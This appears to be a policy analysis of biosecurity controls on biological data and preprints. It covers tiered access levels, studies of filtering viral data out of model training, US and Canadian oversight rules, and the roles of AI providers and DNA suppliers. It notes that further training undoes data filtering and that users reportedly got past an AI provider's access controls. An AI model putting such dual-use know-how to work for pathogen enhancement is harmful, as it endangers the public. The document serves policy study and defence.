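A model can learn from data that people don't understand well enough to misuse themselves. Suppose a group measures a property of thousands of variants of a virus and attaches the results to its paper as a file. The paper reports an average and a few examples, and no reader could do much with the rest. A model trained on that file and many similar ones might learn to predict the property for variants that nobody has measured.

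The hazard would then lie in the trained model, even if none of the papers it drew on contained a dangerous finding. A screener might correctly conclude for every paper that someone could do very little with its findings.

AI developers can train LLMs on the text of preprints and specialised biological models on the attached data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that the concern was the specialised models, not off-the-shelf chatbots. That distinction is fading. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave general-purpose models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and had them predict what came next. Claude Fable 5.2 outperformed every open protein model in the comparison. Because the test used bacterial proteins, it doesn't show whether Anthropic excluded viral data from training.

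### The five levels

| Level | Data, in general terms | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Data linking viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
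| 3 | Data linking viruses likely to infect people to traits such as how easily they spread | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential human pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

Bloomfield and colleagues place the vast majority of biological data at level 0. The level names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

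Each level would add to the controls of the level below. At level 1, the data's host would log who downloads what, cap the amount, and look for unusual activity, such as a surge in one person's downloads. Level 2 would add a physical security key for logging in and hidden markers that help trace a leaked copy to its source.

From level 3 up, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data and does not let users download them. Scientists and their institutions would sign an agreement, then the scientists would submit programs to run on isolated machines. Someone would check the results before they left the system. OpenSAFELY, an English platform for health records, already works this way to protect privacy. Bloomfield and colleagues would add a check for dangerous biological content and keep any model trained on the most hazardous data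 inside the system.

The levels cover only viruses, so the botulinum toxin sequence that the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* withheld would be level 0. The scheme also classifies data rather than conclusions, so it would not have covered the horsepox paper's main finding, that the project had worked.

### Whether withholding data limits a model

Bloomfield and colleagues base their case partly on ESM3 and Evo 2, two biological models whose developers left viral data out of the training set. Both models did poorly on tests involving the missing viruses. Some of the proposal's authors then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting other such sequences it had not seen. This supports the claim that the data matter, but also shows that users can undo such exclusions.

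Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, training otherwise identical models with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on most tests of other proteins. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size.

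For one mid-sized model, filtering out only proteins from viruses that infect people removed 0.11% of the collection and raised the model's prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102 units. Filtering out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8% and raised the error by 0.161 units. The narrower filter therefore produced about 63% of the increase in error while removing about one-fortieth as much data, which fits the proposal's claim that a small set of restrictions could be enough.

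However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and on one test some other families showed almost none. The missing data are public, and further training on them restored nearly all the lost performance at little cost. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* likewise concludes that current filtering may not be very effective on its own.

Maiwald and colleagues consider their results encouraging for controls on data, because their models needed examples from a particular family of viruses and did not readily learn about it from other families. Two of the team also co-wrote the longer version of the proposal, so their endorsement is not independent. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The team withheld its models, filtered data and further-training code when it posted the paper on arXiv because the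 findings could themselves be an information hazard, although arXiv's moderation policy would not have required this.

The main evidence for models that learn from text is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several LLMs from scratch after removing documents about dual-use biology. Their strict filter was a word list, and it discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version sent suspicious documents from the final phase to a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples, and discarded about half as many documents from that phase as the strict filter did. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

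The filtered models scored close to chance in one of two formats on harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their general abilities did not decline. They also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

Filtering the training data did not stop models from using information they were given after training. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. A model that has never trained on a preprint can therefore still use it if a search tool finds it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could also read the abstract, so the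 model may add little.

This limit matters less for the datasets in the proposal, because looking up thousands of measurements cannot replace training on them. Data are also expensive to produce. O'Brien and colleagues note that the comparatively harmless collection they used cost more than $200,000, including its test questions. If computing is cheap and good data are scarce, restricting the data is the more promising control. *ReproBAIT* (2026) found that AI agents could rebuild some biological tools from published descriptions when they had the training data, so withholding code alone may not be enough.

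The ranking of the levels has less support than the general claim. It assumes that data linking a virus to its traits are more hazardous than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences only. If larger models can do the same for the traits of most concern, the strictest controls would protect the wrong data. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses and want researchers to test them by adding or removing particular datasets and measuring the effect.

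### Who classifies the data

The lead scientist would assign a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would then review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and would itself review some of the more worrying kinds of experiment. By contrast, the board that reviewed the H5N1 research saw only finished manuscripts.

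Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little to local judgement. They criticise existing dual-use policies for making scientists decide whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They expect the Board to replace it with regularly revised lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

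They also want a neutral authority, because the agencies and committees that oversee research often fund it or belong to the same institution. But under their plan the scientist still makes the first classification, and the reviewing committee may sit at the scientist's own university. This is probably unavoidable given the number of projects, but it makes clear rules more important, because it is much easier for an outsider to check whether someone applied a list correctly than whether their judgement was sound.

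Scientists could appeal to an independent body. This part of the plan responds to experience with NIH, whose committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Researchers have complained that some refusals seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues do not say how many days a decision should take. A guarantee of a timely decision means little without a deadline and a rule for what happens when the committee misses it.

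The rules would apply to everyone, including companies and universities that pay for their own work, so in principle they would have covered the Boston University experiments. They would require a law, however, and *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report published in August (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), found that Congress had yet to pass any safety requirements for AI models or their biological risks. If Congress doesn't act, Bloomfield and colleagues want NIH or similar agencies to start with their own rules. Those would probably bind only the institutions that the agencies fund, leaving the gap that the Boston case exposed.

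### Public data and countries that stay out

The proposal covers only newly created data, so everything already online would stay there, including the sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their filtered models. The amount of protection depends on how quickly new data accumulate. If the relevant data doubled every three years, the data already public when controls began would make up half of the total after three years and a quarter after six. But the old data would be no less useful, and they may already be enough for some purposes.

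The outlook is better for levels 3 and 4 than for level 1. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Much of the data a model would need to learn about dangerous traits may therefore not exist yet.

Data also cross borders easily. Bloomfield and colleagues say their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect governments to agree because none benefits from the spread of these abilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for large-scale cooperation on data. But that project was about sharing data, and rules on withholding it are harder to verify.

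In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a US commission on biotechnology says that China collects public biological data from around the world while closing off its own. If so, US controls would still deny China some new American data, but they would not stop Chinese laboratories from producing their own data. The commission also wants the Department of Energy to build a single entry point to high-quality data for researchers. This gateway could be used to apply the biosecurity data levels, though its purpose would be to widen access.

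### The cost to vaccine and surveillance research

Most of the burden would fall on people who study viruses, including those who develop vaccines and track outbreaks. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the most competitive AI models use all available data, but the main way to keep hazardous data out is to exclude large amounts. Bloomfield and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by letting approved scientists train models inside a secure environment. But existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, and the computing would be expensive. The group wants Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees covering some of the running costs.

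Level 1 is also broad for a proposal that emphasises narrow restrictions. A literal reading would include every new genome that health agencies publish to track flu. Managed access at this level might require little more than registration, but even that would end anonymous downloads. Pannu defends this, telling Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post such data where no one can track who downloads them.

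Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia post that otherwise praises the proposal, argues that this exception would probably come too late. The first genome of the COVID-19 virus appeared on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Vaccine developers were using early data to choose candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early laboratory work would probably have been level 3 or 4, so an expert panel would have had to release it before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

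Letting restrictions lapse automatically when a health authority reports a new human outbreak would help. The panel could meet afterwards to decide whether to restore them, but any data released in the meantime would remain available for training models.

More broadly, the authors reply that some form of control is likely anyway, and that a considered system is better than one improvised after an accident or attack. They also argue that controlling the data could make it safer to release models openly, since fewer people could retrain them for dangerous purposes. Pannu told Axios that developers currently have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some guess what to leave out.

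### What a preprint server would have to do

If the system existed, a preprint server's submission form could ask for the dataset's level, the committee that confirmed it and a reference number. Staff could check these details with the committee, so they would not have to classify the data themselves.

Screeners would still have to notice when the declared level did not fit the paper, for instance if a paper declared as level 0 reported new measurements of how a human virus spreads. About 4.5% of bioRxiv papers passed the word filter that Sharma and colleagues used. If the same share of the roughly 7,000 papers that bioRxiv and medRxiv receive each month needed a check, screeners would have to check 315 papers a month, which would take about 53 hours at ten minutes each. The real number could be quite different, because the filter searched for dangerous agents, not types of data.

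If a paper came with controlled data, the server would refuse the data files but otherwise treat the paper like any other whose data is under managed access. But many papers also contain a small table of the same kind of data. If the Board set limits by quantity, a screener could compare the table with the limit instead of guessing how much a model might learn from it.

arXiv would face a different problem, since its authors are more likely to post a link to a trained model than a file of measurements. A model trained on restricted data can carry some of their value out of the secure environment. arXiv could ask whether the authors had used controlled data and, if so, require proof that the environment's operators had approved the model's release.

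Papers from countries without the system would arrive with no assigned level. Refusing them would penalise scientists for their governments' inaction, but posting them unchecked would leave the data uncontrolled. A server could ask its own experts to review the few that appeared to contain level 3 or 4 data, but the proposal was meant to relieve them of that judgement.

Under this scheme, the text of a preprint would stay public, so AI developers could still train on it. A server could label a sensitive paper for exclusion from training, but the label would also draw readers' attention to the paper, as would the public tick boxes that Sharma and colleagues suggested. openRxiv has reserved the right to limit automated downloading, but such limits do not apply to copies held elsewhere. A server could instead give a confidential list of sensitive papers to developers who agreed to filter their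 training data, though it would have no influence over other developers.

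## Where oversight can act before and after a preprint

The staff of a preprint server can decide only whether to post a paper. Other people can refuse to fund a project, stop its experiments, close the scientist's AI account or decline to make the DNA the scientist orders. Each of these people sees a different part of the research and has power over different people. The table compares them, using US rules where national law matters.

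| Stage | What people there see | Whom they cover | What they can do | How soon they must act | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | The plan | Applicants and grant holders | Refuse, set conditions, withdraw money | Before the award | Applicants can write more proposals |
| University or other institution | The plan, the laboratory and often the results | Its own staff | Stop the work, secure samples | Before work starts, and at once after a surprise | More of the work happens outside the laboratory |
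| AI provider | What users type and upload | Its own users, in any country | Block answers, close accounts, report misuse | While the user waits | AI creates this stage |
| DNA supplier | The order and the customer | Its own customers | Refuse or report an order | Before shipping | AI can design unfamiliar sequences |
| Preprint server | The finished manuscript | Everyone who submits | Decline, hold, alert others | Within days | More papers, with more fluent prose |
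| Journal | The manuscript and expert reviews | Everyone who submits | Refuse, ask for cuts | Within months | Reviewers may hand the job to an LLM |
| Response after posting | The public paper and reactions to it | Anyone whose paper attracts attention | Withdraw the paper, question the authors, cut funding | Within hours, before copies spread | Software can scan new papers, and also copy them |

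The people who can do the most about a hazardous project tend to have power over the fewest scientists. A funder can prevent the work, but only if the scientist wants its money. A preprint server receives papers from scientists unknown to any funder, but by then the work is done, and the server's staff have little time to screen each paper. bioRxiv usually screens a manuscript in one or two days, whereas under the newest US policy a federal panel should normally review a risky proposal within 90 days.

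### US policy from 2024 to 2026

The US policy on DURC and PEPPs dates from May 2024, but NIH only began to apply it to grants on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for its replacement. The order also directed agencies to end or suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defined as experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. NIH (2025) announced in June that it would start cutting off projects immediately. Funders paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

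The replacement came on 20 July 2026, so NIH had used the 2024 policy for a little over 14 months. Scientists knew throughout that it would not last.

Under the 2024 policy, scientists could do risky research if the funding agency approved their plan for reducing the risks. The United States Government now refuses to fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all. A project counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The new policy takes the seven outcomes from the executive order but slightly broadens one of them. In NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025, that outcome covered only the susceptibility of people, and the policy adds animals and plants.

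Projects that could lead to one of these outcomes can still get funding after a longer review. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a university review body with at least five expert members analyse the risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, they also write a risk plan, and a single federal panel of officials and experts advises the agency. The plan must change the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function work takes place, rather than explain how to do that work safely, as it might have done before.

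If a project becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and universities that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and their eligibility for new life-science grants for up to five years. The federal panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said they had nothing to declare.

Much of this oversight was not yet in place in late 2026. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, mid-November and mid-January 2027. In late November, NIH's guidance was still among the future developments in *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes. NIH had said that potentially dangerous projects it had already identified would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. Universities have until mid-January to set up their review bodies,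 but CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the policy is inconsistent about which universities need one.

The policy partly closes the gap that the Boston University preprint exposed. A university that receives federal life-science money must assess all its life-science research, whoever pays for it. Once a year, it must tell its main federal funder about any work in the two risky categories that was funded from other sources. But even under this policy, NIH might have learned of the Boston experiments only after the preprint appeared. The university might also have reported nothing, since it insisted that the work involved no gain of function.

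The government encourages, but does not require, organisations that take no federal money to follow similar procedures. It acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop dangerous research everywhere in the country, and has asked a group of agencies to look into it.

Even supporters of tighter oversight have doubts about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who commented on the Boston preprint, said the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The 40 paused projects are some evidence for her view, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd focus for a policy about catastrophic risk.

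### What the policies say about publication

The 2024 policy dealt with publication in advance, through the risk plan. The executive order set no rules for publishing.

The 2026 policy keeps the idea of planning ahead. A risk plan can require a team to tell a journal's publisher about the work before submitting a manuscript, and a funder can make limits on sharing information a condition of the grant. The policy also encourages "publication outlets" to set up procedures to review potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and suggests that editors examine such manuscripts more strictly than usual. None of these measures is binding on publishers, and the United States Government says the policy is not intended to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

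One provision of the policy could be useful to preprint servers, though the policy never mentions them. Authors must describe their precautions and any limits on information that their funder imposed, and say whether their university's review body has examined the work, but only if an outlet asks them to identify such research in their cover letters. A preprint server could reasonably count as a publication outlet, so openRxiv might obtain these details from federally funded authors just by adding a question to its submission form.

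The government counts an information hazard as a serious consequence, but prohibits purely computational work only if it involves a country, institution or person on its list of concerns. The rules apply once scientists propose to make what they have designed. A hazardous prediction that nobody plans to test in a laboratory could therefore reach a preprint server without any federal panel seeing it. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's own AI Action Plan, which warned a year earlier that AI could open new routes to harmful pathogens.

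### Canada's rule

Musunuri and colleagues reported in 2021 that every Canadian institution working with pathogens or toxins had to assess the dual-use risks of its research, whatever the source of its funding. Under that rule, Boston University could not have argued that its experiments were exempt because it had paid for them itself. The rule would also apply to a company with no government grants.

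The Canadian rule also has a gap, because someone who works only on a computer has no pathogens and may therefore have no duty to assess anything. The US policy is broader in this respect, because universities that receive federal money must at least check their computational projects against the definitions.

Many countries have much less oversight. Musunuri and colleagues list the dual-use scores that the Global Health Security Index gave ten countries with large numbers of COVID-19 papers. Six of the countries, including China, Germany and France, scored zero out of 100. Canada scored 33.3 and the United States 50, but the score also reflects whether a country screens DNA orders, so the difference doesn't show that US research oversight was stricter than Canada's.

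### AI companies and DNA suppliers

A scientist may describe a project to an AI model months before any funder or committee hears about it. The company that runs the model is a newer checkpoint and potentially the earliest. It can train the model to refuse some biological questions, filter the answers, check who its customers are, and search stored conversations for signs of misuse. If it finds any, it can close the account and alert the authorities.

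Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed some results of its monitoring on 10 September 2026. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people might have been using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses.

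Anthropic took the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" had links to substantial dual-use research and routinely got past its access controls. It did not conclude that Claude was making an attack imminent. The disclosure shows that a provider can notice projects that a US funder would probably never see. It also shows that Anthropic's controls are far from reliable, and nobody outside the company can tell how many cases it missed.

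Anthropic also said that it was difficult to determine what users intended. A vaccine laboratory and someone planning harm could ask about a virus in identical words. The company argued that providers will need "account and institutional signals" to check whether a user is legitimate, and will have to retain some data to detect misuse.

Both measures have drawbacks. Institutional checks favour people who belong to an institution, as managed access does. Retained data could include drafts of unpublished papers, which editors would prefer AI companies to delete. Sensitive research could leak from a provider that keeps a lot of data, but without any data the provider will struggle to investigate misuse.

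AI companies can reach users in any country, however those users fund their work. But each company sees only its own customers, and it cannot see what people do with a downloadable model on their own computers. Companies also differ widely in which biology questions their models refuse. Bettelheim and Owens describe the companies' consultations with US officials about risks as voluntary, and report growing calls for the government to review new models itself.

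AI providers and preprint servers do not appear to warn each other about worrying projects. If a company closes an account over such a project and a paper from it reaches bioRxiv a year later, the screeners probably won't know about the closure. A confidential warning would help them, but the company might have misjudged an innocent scientist, so the server should treat the warning as a reason to read the paper more carefully, not as grounds for refusing it.

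DNA suppliers get involved when someone wants to turn a design into physical material, which may happen before or after a preprint. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, check their customers' identity and report flagged orders. The rules also cover machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. NIH grant holders have until July 2027 to comply for DNA and October 2027 for the machines. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. In a June open letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking for a law that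 would cover them, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A Senate bill described in AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* would require every supplier with US customers to screen its orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks such a requirement could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

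### Four views on where to act

Smith and Sandbrink put most weight on oversight early in research, as do Musunuri and colleagues. Their best argument is that scientists and funders can still choose a safer project with the same purpose at that stage. For instance, Musunuri and colleagues suggest putting more money into mRNA vaccines, which they associate with few dual-use risks. They also prefer monitoring people for new infections to collecting animal viruses on a huge scale.

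The main objection to early review is that reviewers have to guess what a project will find. If they guess cautiously, they stop useful work, as critics of the US policy fear. Reviewers also see only projects that need a grant or an institution's permission. Musunuri and colleagues accept that many concerns become apparent only when scientists write up their results, and want review to continue through to publication.

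Sharma and colleagues, who tested an LLM on bioRxiv abstracts, focus on the published information itself. Screening at the server reaches scientists in any country whom no funder or committee has reviewed, and it needs no new law. But it happens after the research is done, and nobody knows how many hazardous papers it would catch. These are good reasons not to rely on a server alone, but its screening still has some value.

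NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* focuses on what AI lets people do, warning that it could help less skilled people cause harm and increase the harm experts can cause. This focus supports controls on models and materials, because a person with dangerous information still needs the ability to use it. Such controls can also reach people who never publish. The signatories include James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, Tom Inglesby and an Anthropic employee. Jonas Sandbrink, who co-wrote both papers in favour of early oversight, also signed it, so he evidently sees the two approaches as compatible.

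The statement is vague about how the controls would work. It calls for "governance mechanisms" and "technical guardrails" but leaves the recommended actions to a separate announcement. It also warns that AI could weaken DNA-order screening, one of the main controls on materials. If a capable model is already free to download, a provider can't stop someone from using it by closing their account. The case for acting rests partly on expert opinion. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI already added meaningfully to the risk of biological weapons or would within two to three years. The survey measures experts' concern, which may differ from the actual increase in risk.

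The first argument for leaving publication open is that hazardous papers are so rare that almost any check will mostly delay harmless ones. Musunuri and colleagues, who favour more oversight, list several benefits of preprints that such delays would reduce, including quicker discussion, collaboration between fields and help for early-career scientists. Someone who holds this view can still support strict controls on DNA, which limit what people make but leave them free to read and write what they like.

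However, nobody can reverse the mistake once a hazardous paper has spread. A server that held back a few papers a year would also preserve nearly all the benefits of openness, if it could identify those papers without delaying hundreds of others.

### An unaffiliated author and a university team

Suppose a retired programmer uses public data to predict how some proteins behave, then has an LLM draft a paper about the results. She has no grant, employer or ethics committee. Her findings are harmless, but others can't know that until someone with the right training has read them.

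The researcher never applies for money, so no funder sees the project, and no university committee sees it either. The US policy covers scientists who seek or receive federal funds and the institutions that employ them, so it doesn't require her to declare anything. Canada's duty falls on institutions that work with pathogens or toxins, and she has neither. She also doesn't order any DNA, so suppliers have no order to screen.

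The AI company may see her draft if she uses a model that runs on its computers. A filter might block some of her questions. If the company used institutional affiliation to judge users, it might restrict her account because she has none, even though her questions are innocent. If she runs a model on her own computer, the company sees neither her draft nor her questions.

The preprint server is then the first place where anyone is likely to examine the paper. But bioRxiv would turn her away whatever the paper said, because she has no affiliation. arXiv could accept the paper if an established author endorsed her, but it doesn't ask its moderators to look for hazards. One server could refuse the paper and the other accept it without anyone having considered whether her findings were dangerous.

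If she also sent the paper to a journal, an editor might ask which authority had approved the work. She could truthfully answer that none had, since none was responsible for overseeing it. After she posted the preprint, a worried reader could write to her or to the server, but she would have no employer to contact or grant that could be suspended.

Early oversight therefore does not affect her project. Controls on models might, depending on which model she uses, and controls on DNA would matter only if she or a reader tried to make something. Screening at the server could affect it only if the screening included reading the paper for hazards. Open publication would suit her best because her work is harmless, but if it were hazardous, nobody would have a chance to notice in time.

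A university team doing the same research with an NIH grant must write its proposal largely itself, because NIH will not consider applications substantially developed by AI. NIH also accepts no more than six applications a year from each lead scientist. The lead scientist states in writing whether the work could be dangerous gain-of-function research. The university checks that statement and certifies the application, and NIH reviews it. When the team submits a preprint, the server's staff can contact the university. If a problem emerges after posting, NIH can question the university, as it did in Boston, or withdraw its money.

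Many more people handle the team's project, but they may not examine it closely. Since the work is purely computational, the lead scientist will probably declare nothing, and the university and NIH may accept that without further thought. If the team later wants to make one of its designs in a laboratory, it will have to assess the project again and may need the federal panel's review. It will also have to order from an approved supplier once that rule takes effect.

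A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether the reviewers think for themselves. Suppose a paper contains a hazard that its authors have overlooked, and that each outside check has a 50% chance of catching it. Leave the AI company aside, since both papers might pass through one. If the programmer's paper reaches a server that looks for hazards, it faces one check and has a 50% chance of getting through. The team's paper faces three, at the university, NIH and the server. If they are independent, the chance of missing the hazard is:

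0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If the university and NIH simply accept the lead scientist's statement, only the server's check remains and the chance returns to 50%. Federal audits would lower it slightly, to about 44% if auditors examined a quarter of all such statements and caught half the overlooked hazards among them. The US policy tells funding agencies to look for dangerous research that scientists have failed to identify. This would make the agencies' check more independent, but they will have to do it for every life-science proposal they consider.

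A server can't fix the earlier stages of oversight, but it could ask every author who, if anyone, has already assessed the work for possible misuse. If a university committee has, screeners could ask what it concluded. If nobody has, as in the programmer's case, screeners could send a paper in a relevant field to a specialist before posting it. To do this, openRxiv would have to relax its affiliation rule and find another way to hold independent authors accountable. The server would then examine the papers that had received the least scrutiny, and the programmer would get a decision based on her work.
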